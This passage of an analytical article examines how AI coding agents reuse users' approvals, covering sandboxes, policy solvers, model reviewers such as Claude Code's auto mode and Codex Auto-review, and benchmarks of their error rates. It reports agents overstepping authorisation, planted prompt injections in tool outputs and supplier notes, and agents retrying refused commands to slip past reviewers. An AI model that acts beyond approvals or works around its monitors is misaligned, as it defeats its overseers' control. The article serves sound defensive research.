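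This suggests people will grant standing permissions more readily when they can limit them. The study doesn't show whether they would choose the right limits over months of work. Its sessions lasted about an hour, with a researcher present, and only three of the 16 participants had said beforehand that they read permission prompts carefully.

### Effect contracts

ConLeash relies on a model's guess because tools rarely come with a reliable account of what they do. Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts*, which list the resources a tool operation may access, what data it may send and to whom, and what it may change in other systems. A contract for `send_invoice` might state that the operation reads one order, sends the amount and the customer's address to the billing service, creates an invoice and emails the customer. The software could check each item against the approval before making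 the call.

A contract that lists effects the tool can't produce causes needless prompts, while leaving out a real effect can cause an approval to be reused wrongly. For tools whose code is private, Zhou and Zhang suggest combining the developer's description with trial runs and records of outgoing data, and marking any effect that remains uncertain. A cautious matching rule would treat these uncertain effects as outside the boundary.

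Zhou and Zhang also write their condition, that the controls let through only what the approved policy permits, as a formula:

α(𝓔(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the credentials and checks that enforce it. 𝓔(M(P)) is everything those controls let through, and α translates this into the policy's terms. ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits.

In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the software then issues a credential that permits sending any mail. If the agent addresses the summary to Bob, the mail service accepts the credential and delivers the summary. The credential omits the recipient, as does the label `extnet`.

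A program can check the condition, provided that the policy and the contracts use a sufficiently simple language, α includes every resource a call might reach, and the tool cannot bypass the controls.

### Comparing policies with a solver

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, compares boundaries this way every day. Its customers write policies that state who may do what to which resources. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, a tool that turns a policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. Policy X is no more permissive than policy Y if X ⇒ Y is true for every possible request, which an SMT solver can check.

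One of their examples concerns files for a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. The solver proves X ⇒ Y. The reverse is false, because Y also lets students read the class roster and strangers read the answers. Somebody checking Y by eye could easily notice the exception for students but miss that strangers have access.

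Zelkova compares two policies and reports whether the first is less permissive, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable. It returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or a policy contains something it can't handle. The comparison is possible because the policy language has no loops or arithmetic. Comparing policies is still PSPACE-complete, but on a million randomly chosen questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds.

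The same comparison could help when an agent requests revised permissions. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a check that highlights any access an edited policy grants that the existing version doesn't. An agent's supervising software could skip the prompt if the revised permissions allow nothing new.

The comparison has to include every policy that affects a request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a role called Ace in one AWS account tries to read photos that belong to another account. The owner of the photos grants access to Ace's account, and that account's administrator passes the access on to Ace. The owner's policy never mentions Ace, so analysing it alone gives "denied", although AWS allows the request. A developer's saved approvals could interact with a company's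 rules just as confusingly.

AWS now uses policies to control agents too. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call against the customer's policies and blocks any call that no policy permits. AWS argues that this can work at scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. The policies are written in Cedar, which has its own analysis tool. AWS designed that tool to sort pairs of policy sets into the same four categories as Zelkova.

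However, a solver compares only what the policies permit. If both versions allow `send_invoice`, it won't detect that the supplier has changed what `send_invoice` does.

### The sandbox as the widest boundary

With a sandbox, the software can largely stop examining individual commands, because the operating system blocks any program from reaching a forbidden file or network address. By default, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit them and run commands in the project folder without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or to use the network.

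This avoids the halting problem, because the software no longer has to predict what a script will do. When `customers.csv` is read-only in the sandbox, the operating system blocks the deletion if `extra.sh` ever attempts it.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, adding a sandbox to Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox lets commands read files and write inside the project folder, but denies them network access by default. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the reduction or how many users it included. The figure also doesn't show how often users would have refused the actions that no longer caused a prompt.

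The boundary applies only to what runs inside it. Anthropic warns that the sandbox built into Claude Code restricts shell commands, but that file tools and MCP servers run outside it. If the agent sends invoices through an MCP server, the sandbox doesn't limit whom the agent bills.

### Unwanted actions inside the boundary

A boundary wide enough to avoid most approval prompts will also allow actions the developer doesn't want. An agent that can write to the project folder can ruin a week's work there. Allowing a web address allows everything the agent can do at that address. Anthropic now takes this view, having found that an attacker could use an approved address to leak files. If the developer allows the billing service's address so that the agent can look up invoices, the agent may also be able to issue refunds.

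Defenders of boundaries reply that the developer can choose narrower ones. ConLeash can tie an email's attachment to its recipient, so that permission to send a brochure to one client doesn't cover sending the accounts to another. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, can open a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deleting. This helps prevent careless deletions, but a program with write permission can often still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them.

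The other part of the reply is to add fixed prohibitions inside the boundary. Codex keeps the project's `.git` folder, which stores version history, read-only even though the agent can edit the files around it. In its network rules, a ban on a site overrides any permission. ConLeash lets users write their own prohibitions, and in the study it correctly enforced 45 of the 48 they wrote. The other three, such as an instruction not to touch the user's photos, were too vague.

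Prohibitions only help with dangers that somebody anticipated, and narrower boundaries bring back some of the prompts. How much this matters depends on the action. When the agent reads source code or clears the build folder, the developer rarely cares which file comes next, so a wide boundary saves many prompts at little risk. When the agent sends invoices, the recipient, the amount and the number of invoices all matter, and a boundary that fixes all three covers little more than the exact request.

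## Sixth view: a model judges whether the earlier approval applies

Under the sixth view, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the developer's words cover the new action. Suppose the developer approves the invoice for order 1042 and types, "Same for the other June orders, but leave Tom's until he confirms his address." The agent then proposes `send_invoice(order=1043)`. The developer has already agreed to this if it is one of Mia's June orders, but if it is Tom's, approval depends on whether he has confirmed his address. The command contains only the order number, and the developer would have to rewrite a boundary after every such remark.

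The case for this view is that the meaning of a "yes" depends largely on what the person said before and after it. People state exceptions in passing and change their minds halfway through a task. If the developer types "don't push until I review", Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code blocks a push that its default rules would allow. The block lasts until the developer lifts it, even if the agent decides the review has happened. Fixed rules can't enforce an instruction like this unless somebody stops to write a rule for it.

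Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some evidence that the conversation matters. Anthropic tried a version of its reviewer that received the agent's tool calls but not the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

### How the deployed reviewers work

Claude Code, Codex and Visual Studio Code all offer a model that reviews actions in place of the user:

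| | What it reviews | What it receives | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Actions that saved rules, read-only tools and edits inside the project leave open | The user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's written instructions | The agent looks for a safer way |
| Codex's Auto-review | Actions that need approval, mostly because they would leave the sandbox | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and tool calls with their outputs | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user |
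| Visual Studio Code's Assisted permissions | Each tool call | Not documented | The user gets a prompt |

Microsoft warns that the judge in Visual Studio Code can make mistakes, but gives no error rates. New Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode by default since August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

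Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a second stage reads the same material and reasons before deciding. The classifier checks the action against a list of things to block, then against exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the request has to be specific. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's published history, but "force-push this branch" does. The classifier blocks a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them.

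Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that claims in them, such as that the user "implicitly approved it earlier", can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removes tool outputs because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file.

This protection also withholds useful information from the classifier. In the example above, the agent learned from the shop's database that 1043 is a June order, but the classifier never receives that answer. Anthropic describes the same problem with job numbers, where the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. Similarly, Anthropic's classifier blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if the command identifies the folder only by a variable whose value came from earlier output, so the agent has to write out the path. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts about the state, including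 whether a folder has unsaved changes and whether code is going to a public or private destination.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the opposite choice. The Codex reviewer receives tool outputs and can run read-only checks, so it could find out that 1043 is a June order. But it could also read a customer's note on the order saying the owner has approved all invoices.

An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs found fewer successful attacks with Anthropic's reviewer, but it doesn't show whether hiding tool outputs makes a reviewer safer, because the underlying models already differed greatly. With no reviewer, attacks with planted instructions succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a reviewer, none of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against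 GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

### How often they are wrong

Anthropic first tested auto mode on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real "overeager" actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In the overeager actions, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Employees had refused these actions or somebody had flagged them afterwards.

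| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks per 10,000 actions, but it lets through about five more of the 52 overeager actions. The 17% miss rate (nine of 52) is the closest figure to a rate of wrongful reuse, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that somebody noticed.

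In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said or approved covered the action, which is the judgement that approval reuse requires. For example, it took a request for a "clean up" to cover a force-push that the user hadn't mentioned, or an earlier approval to cover a similar action. Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern", and says it has found no change to the instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

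Anthropic's later figures are better, but they measure other things. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), and auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). This is strong evidence that auto mode blocks obviously dangerous commands more reliably than people clicking through prompts. It's weaker evidence about developers in their own projects, because the testers worked in a practice environment where they had little to lose. The study also doesn't test the harder case, in which the user has approved something similar.

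Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. People choose which mode to use, so users in the two groups may have been doing different work.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

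Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a far worse result, a miss rate of 81% on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in running servers and software. Many of the risky changes never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check. This shows that whether an action reaches the classifier can matter as much as the classifier's judgement, though a set of hard cases can't show how often auto mode fails in ordinary work.

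*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way after 4 of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other 3. Manual approval would have caused 720 interruptions.

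An approval rate of 99% shows that the reviewer rarely blocks the agent, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer catches actions it should refuse, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. That is higher than Anthropic's 83% for real ones, but the two companies used different cases, and artificial ones may be easier to recognise.

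### Similar, equivalent or authorised?

These reviewers try to judge whether the user authorised an action. Researchers have also asked models whether two requests are similar and whether two tool calls are equivalent, but the answers to these three questions can differ. `send_invoice(order=1042)` and `show_invoice(order=1042)` look similar, but only the first bills the customer. A retry of `send_invoice(order=1042)` is equivalent to the first call, but the developer may not have authorised the retry.

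### Similarity

Software usually measures the similarity of two texts with *embeddings*. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model produces from a text. You can picture it as an arrow, and texts with related meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the directions are identical.

In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, Basu (2026) studies software that saves an agent's plan for one request and reuses it for later ones. Reusing a plan is different from reusing an approval, but it can go wrong in the same two ways. "Check email" and "send email" have a similarity of 0.91, although they need different tools. "Check NVDA price" and "What's NVDA trading at?" mean the same thing but score only about 0.65. With a threshold of 0.85, the software wrongly treats the first pair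 as equivalent and the second as different. No threshold classifies both pairs correctly, because the pair that should be kept apart has the higher score.

Basu tested this method on 20 kinds of everyday requests. With a threshold of 0.70, the software reused a plan for 16.9% of the requests, and 83.1% of the reused plans were right. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cut reuse to 5.6% of requests but improved accuracy only to 84.8%. Fingerprints that replace names with placeholders matched 69.3% of requests, but only 48.1% of the matches were right, partly because "Check email from Alice" and "Send email to Alice" reduce to similar templates.

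Basu's alternative is a small model trained on eight examples of each kind of request. It sorts requests by action and target, and declines to answer when its confidence is too low:

| Test set | Minimum confidence | Requests answered | Wrong answers among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kinds of request | none | 100% | 7.6% |
| | 0.25 | 88.0% | 4.6% |
| | 0.35 | 58.5% | 1.4% |
| 20 kinds of request | none | 100% | 44.3% |
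| | 0.20 | 16.4% | 15.2% |
| | 0.30 | 3.2% | 0% |

The last row covers only nine requests, too few to show that the error rate is really low.

Basu also shows how to choose the minimum confidence so that wrongful reuse stays below a chosen rate α. Somebody labels n sample requests by hand, and the software picks the lowest threshold for which

R + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n) ≤ α.

R is the share of samples on which the software would wrongly reuse an approval, K is the number of thresholds it tries, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 20 thresholds and δ = 5%, keeping wrongful reuse below 1% requires about 30,000 labelled samples, even if the model makes no mistakes on them. Basu also gives a tighter formula that reduces this to about 1,230. Either way, the guarantee holds only if later requests resemble the samples, and an attacker can make sure they don't.

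Even a perfect version of Basu's model would be too loose for approvals, because it is designed to leave out names and amounts, much as PostgreSQL's fingerprints leave out constants. For example, "Check email from Alice" and "Check email from Bob" share a plan.

### Equivalence

In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. They had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, compare pairs of tool calls and label each pair "entailment" if the calls do the same thing, "contradiction" if they are incompatible, or "neutral" if the case is unclear.

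| Pairs of calls | Number | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool, same arguments | 1,602 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Same tool, different arguments | 343 | 6.1% | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Different tools | 695 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

These results provide little evidence about whether a model can recognise when two differently worded calls have the same effect. Abichandani and colleagues sorted the pairs with a program that compared tool names and arguments, so a model could score perfectly by checking whether the text matches. Ordinary software does this without error, but GPT-4.1 labelled about 37 identical pairs contradictory.

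The difficult cases are pairs of actions with different text but the same consequence. For example, moving a file with one tool can have the same outcome as copying it with a second tool and deleting the original with a third. The test has no category for such pairs. GPT-4.1 labelled 6.1% of calls with different arguments as doing the same thing. Those labels could be mistakes, or they could be correct, for example if one call spelled out a default value that the other left out.

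Abichandani and colleagues checked by hand what the calls in 30 pairs would do, and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 29. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and they don't report how many of the pairs were worded differently but equivalent. Four other language models agreed with GPT-4.1 on 95% to 98% of a sample, but this could also happen if all five models relied on the wording. A better test would run both calls from the same starting state, compare the effect diffs, and include many pairs whose wording is misleading.

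### Objections from supporters of boundaries

People who prefer fixed boundaries object that a model may judge the same action differently on different occasions. Abichandani and colleagues explain that always choosing the model's most probable next word doesn't fully prevent this, because tiny rounding differences between computers can change which word is most probable. The judgment may also change as the conversation gets longer, because the model is then reading different text.

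An agent that keeps trying variants of a refused command is more likely to get one past the reviewer. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of succeeding, at least one of three would get through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The real figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that refuses a command will usually refuse a close variant too. Anthropic still pauses auto mode after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. OpenAI interrupts Codex after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, and tells the agent not to use a workaround to reach the same outcome.

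Software can also store a verdict and reuse it. Auto mode reuses its permission to contact a network address until new content enters the conversation, and then checks the address again. This keeps the answer stable between checks, even when the permission was a mistake.

The second objection is that nobody can inspect a model's judgement in advance, as they could a list of saved rules. The developer can read the model's instructions and measure its error rate, but can't list the actions it will approve. Trębacz and colleagues concede that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and they found ways to mislead it into allowing commands that the user hadn't approved.

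Supporters of model reviewers reply that each decision leaves a record. Vaughan (2026), in *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, shows the record for a command that would give an account wider powers. It lists the risk as high, the user's authorisation as low, and a short explanation. OpenAI (2026) exports approval decisions to its security logs along with the user's requests and the results. These records help a company find mistakes and correct its policy, but only after the action has run. The written explanation may also not be the real reason for the verdict.

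The most serious objection is that a model can treat a single approval as a standing one. A saved rule has a visible limit, and someone can add an expiry time. An earlier "yes" in a conversation has neither, so the model has to guess how far it extends. Anthropic's analysis found that its classifier sometimes guesses too broadly. The problem can get worse when one agent gives a task to another, because the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message and everything in the task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore also checks the task when the first agent hands it over.

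A user's refusal, such as "don't push", can also get lost when Claude Code summarises a long conversation to shorten it. Losing an approval this way causes a needless block, but losing a refusal may lead the agent to do what the user forbade. Anthropic recommends writing a fixed rule for any restriction that has to last.

OpenAI limits how broadly some approvals apply by requiring an exact match. When a user overrules a refusal by Auto-review, the approval covers only that exact action, for one retry in the same context. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

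### Leaving the model only the open cases

The main reply to all these objections is that a model doesn't have to decide everything. In Claude Code, rules that forbid an action or require a prompt apply before the classifier runs, so its mistakes can't override them. A developer who wants to see every invoice can require a prompt for `send_invoice` and leave auto mode on for everything else. In Codex, the sandbox handles most actions, and OpenAI advises users to adjust it if too many harmless requests reach the reviewer.

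This limits the damage, but in the remaining cases the model's judgment replaces a prompt to the user. Each time the model wrongly decides that an earlier approval applies, the agent takes an action the user would otherwise have had the chance to refuse.

A model can also narrow an existing approval. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside saved rules that would allow almost any program, such as one for every command that starts with `python`. The classifier then reviews the commands those rules would have allowed. If the software reuses an approval only when a rule matches and the model also judges that it applies, the model's mistakes can only cause extra prompts or fail to catch the rule's errors.

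The shop could let the model decide alone about installing a package the project already lists, but require both a rule and the model's agreement before deleting orders. For high-stakes changes to systems that customers use, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

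## Whether an action's wording can stand for its consequence

The first two views rely on wording. If a command matches one the developer approved, the software treats it as if it will do much the same thing. Supporters of the proof and observed-effects views think this assumption is unsafe. Researchers can test the assumption by keeping the wording fixed, changing something else, and checking whether a rule detects the change.

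### The same command with different code behind it

Wu and colleagues start from the command `make clean && make`, which usually deletes generated files and rebuilds a project. But `make clean` runs whatever the project's Makefile lists under "clean". In one of their two example projects, that deletes only the build folder, while in the other it deletes the source code and the version history. Anyone who judges the command by its text alone has to judge it the same way in both projects.

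Their system, CAPER, runs each shell command in an isolated container before deciding. It records the command's system calls and holds back the output. The raw record is far too long to read, so CAPER reduces it to a short effects report, which lists:

- lasting changes to files, including the altered lines in small text files
- attempts to use the network, and where they were directed
- reads of passwords, keys and similar files
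- the output, and which files the process had read before producing it
- how much the report leaves out

In one set of tests, the median report was 0.9 kilobytes and the median raw record was 62.5 kilobytes. A language model, called the approver, then reads the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the result. Otherwise, CAPER restores the earlier state and gives the agent the approver's reason, so the agent can try something safer.

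Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on the same 102 dangerous tasks as YoloFS. In each, the user asks for something ordinary, such as building the project, and names the tool to run. The tool does the job, but its code also destroys a file that the user never mentioned. Each task also has a *safe twin*, in which the user makes the same request and the agent runs the same command in the same project. Only the tool's code differs, and in the twin it does no damage, so an approver that blocks a twin is always wrong.

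| System | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmful commands blocked | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | – | – |
| CARE | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 67.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 62.7% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| TS-Guard | 94.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| CAPER | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and TS-Guard are language models trained to recognise unsafe requests or actions. The rate of harm was below 100% even without approval because the agent sometimes avoided the harm.

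The five systems that judge text blocked harmful commands and their harmless twins at almost the same rate. This is expected, because an approver that receives the same text in both cases can give different answers only by chance. If it blocks a share b of each group, it misses 1 − b of the harmful commands and needlessly blocks b of the harmless ones, so the two error rates add up to 100% however strict it is.

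The benchmark is designed to be hard for text-based systems. The gap between those systems and CAPER was smaller on SABER, a set of 682 tasks in which the danger is sometimes visible in the request or command. Without approval, harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks, compared with 14.8% to 18.8% with the text-based systems and 6.7% with CAPER. Wu and colleagues had corrected SABER's scoring, but CAPER also did best under the original scoring.

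The auto mode test used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its result isn't an error rate for Anthropic's product as sold. The more useful comparison is within Claude Code, where harm in the 102 tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9% when Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with CAPER and kept the same models.

### Predicting effects and observing them

A supporter of text-based rules could reply that the approver should simply read the code before deciding. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving the same approver different evidence:

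| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

To make the predictions, a model read the command and followed its file references up to three levels deep. Prediction prevented about as much harm as observation. The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% amounts to only four tasks and could be due to chance.

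The large difference is in needless blocks. The approver blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins when it was given predicted effects, but only one when it was given observed effects. This was partly because the model couldn't read compiled programs. The approver blocked all 24 twins that used one, but it also blocked 39 of the other 78, whose code was readable text. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty a prediction leaves. This counts against relying on a model's prediction instead of running the command, but not against proof, since a solver that succeeds gives a definite answer.

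In the last row, the approver did best without the conversation, probably because no user in these tasks wanted the file destroyed, so the damage alone was enough to judge the action. It wouldn't be enough in the shop, where the right answer about deleting 3,040 draft orders depends on what the developer meant to allow.

The report of observed effects also has to be detailed enough. When it left out the altered lines, the number of overwriting tasks that ended in harm rose from 3 to 10, because an overwritten file appeared only as a file whose size had changed. The approver must also use the evidence well. With a weaker model as the approver, the effects report cut needless blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

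Wu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPER has the usual limits of a trial run. It also checks only shell commands, and the approver may misread a report. The tests included no attacker who had adapted to CAPER, for example by spreading a harmful change over several commands.

There is evidence that approvals fail this way in real products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 published security advisories, all for flaws since fixed, in which an agent product ran something the user's approval or the operator's policy didn't cover. In five, something had changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product ran something other than what the approval named, displayed or recorded, such as the same program with different arguments.

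Exact matching would address most of those twelve if the stored request included everything that ran, along with the folder and the machine. The other five also require checking the state. Advisories show that these failures happen, but not how often.

### The same action without the same authority

Suppose the agent calls `send_invoice(order=1043)` because the developer asked for it. In another session, it makes the same call because it follows an instruction in a note in a customer's file. The customer gets the same invoice in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by comparing effects. In the notation used earlier, C(b, t) is the same, but A is different.

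*Same Action, Different Justification*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests pairs of this kind. Both sides of a pair produce the same irreversible action, with the same tool, target and arguments, but only one has a valid justification. The pairs belong to five families:

- In two families, the user's request shows whether the user wanted the action.
- In one, the request is ambiguous.
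- In one, the answer depends on the limits that came with a delegated task.
- In one, it depends on whether trusted records connect the action to the user's request.

Keyword filters separated none of the pairs. A language model that saw the user's input and the action separated the pairs in the first two families but scored 0% on the other three. Stronger models did better on some ambiguous requests, but *Same Action, Different Justification* reports that they stayed near zero on delegated limits and missing records. In the last family, they mostly made the dangerous error of allowing the unjustified action.

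The study's own method, Causal-Chain Authorization, separated all five families. It checks trusted records of where a request came from, what the delegation covered and whether the chain of steps is complete. It also checks that the action fits the user's intent. The perfect score is not very surprising, since the method is given the facts that distinguish the pairs and the study assumes those facts are correct. The result shows that the approver needs this information, but not that a real system can collect it reliably. An unbroken chain doesn't guarantee that the content passed along it is true. The method also can't handle approvals that depend on evidence, such as "send it once Tom confirms his address".

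Models do better when given the missing fact, but they still make many mistakes. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi et al., 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same request, document, tool and target, but differed in a fact such as whether the software had verified the document's author or whether the user's session permitted the action. The models got both cases right in 5.8% of pairs without that fact, which reflects random variation, and in 49% with it.

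Blocking every forbidden call would have raised this only to 63%, because the models often failed to carry out permitted actions. When they gave a reason, it was usually that the data was sensitive. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may use the information better, but no model can do better than chance when the two inputs are identical.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

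*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies a third way wording can mislead. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to put the individual invoice lines into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to email that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but the email would send the invoice lines, which the user ruled out.

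Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review requests from an agent, with 20 people using each of four prompts. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. In two-thirds of those, the violation depended on earlier steps.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
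| Exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact call, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing the exact call helped, but people still approved 52 of 120 unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Stating the combined consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, the estimated rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation ran through several intermediate files, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the combined consequence. The volunteers faced far more violations than a developer normally would, which probably made them more suspicious.

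Software can track the same history automatically. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records which files the agent used to produce each new file, so `report.csv` stays linked to the individual invoice lines. The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. It detected 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 of them when it ran without the accumulated history.

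When the record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of "allowed", and a matching rule could treat that as a reason to ask. Unknown results can be common. In a test with some records missing, blocking them reduced completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%.

### How the six views handle these cases

| View | The invoked code differs | The authority differs | Permitted steps combine |
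|---|---|---|---|
| Exact request | Needs a digest of the code | Needs a record of who asked and for which task | Needs the attachment's contents and origin |
| Normalised text | Misses it | Misses it | Catches only combinations that someone listed |
| Proof | Catches it if the checker can analyse the code, and otherwise asks | Misses it, because the actions are equivalent | Needs a proof about the whole sequence |
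| Observed effects | Catches it if the trial run triggers it | Misses it, because the effects are the same | Needs the history as well as the latest effect diff |
| Granted boundary | Blocks effects outside the boundary but not damage inside it | Needs limits on who may request the action | Can catch it by tracking sensitive data |
| Model's judgement | Needs the observed effects | Can catch it if the conversation shows it | Needs the history |

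A digest would detect the dangerous version of a tool, but it would also trigger a prompt after any harmless edit. An effects report can show that such an edit changed nothing that matters.

Proof and observed effects show what an action will do better than its wording does, but neither can show who wanted it done. The developer's approval therefore has to include who wanted the action done, however the software compares actions.

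### A test of approval reuse

None of these experiments measures how well a rule reuses approvals in ordinary work. The closest is *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared agents with and without earlier approvals after the context had changed. It found that finer matching reduced wrongful reuse but did not eliminate it, though the study concentrates on attacks.

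A more direct test would take approvals that developers gave in real sessions and pair each with a later action. It would need four kinds of pair:

- **Same wording, covered:** the agent reruns `npm test` after a routine edit.
- **Same wording, not covered:** the agent repeats the approved `DELETE` after the colleague has imported 3,000 orders.
- **Different wording, covered:** the agent clears the build folder with `rm` instead of the approved `find` command, and deletes the same replaceable files.
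- **Different wording, not covered:** the agent emails an invoice that the billing service has already sent.

Experiments that keep the wording fixed contain only the first two kinds, so they can't show how many needless prompts a rule causes when the agent rewords a command.

Running the actions would show what they do, but not whether the approval covers them. The developer who gave the approval would have to judge that after seeing the effects, without knowing which rules would have reused the approval. A second reviewer could check a sample of these judgments, since people may change their minds about what they meant.

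Every rule should also be tested on the same later action from the same state. Otherwise, one rule might look safer only because the agent proposed a milder action. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) avoids this problem for permission systems by recording one request from an agent, resetting the state and replaying the request under each policy.

The most informative result would be how often an action with the same wording falls outside the approval, measured separately for each type of action. If this happens in one in 10,000 test runs but one in 50 deletions, wording is a good guide for tests but not for deletions. If a sample of n pairs of actions with the same wording contains no such case, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 pairs. Attacks would need a separate test, because an attacker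 can deliberately create cases that are rare in ordinary work.

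## What strict and loose matching cost

Given the same evidence about an action, a stricter matching rule generally causes fewer wrongful reuses and more needless prompts. Even a designer who knew exactly how often each rule errs would have to decide how many needless prompts to accept to prevent one wrongful reuse. Better evidence, such as an effect diff, can reduce both errors, but a sound rule for arbitrary scripts can't avoid needless prompts altogether.

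The usual approach is to assign a penalty to each error. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assigns 1 point for asking about a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that the software should have blocked. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, the policy with the lowest penalty was to ask about almost everything.

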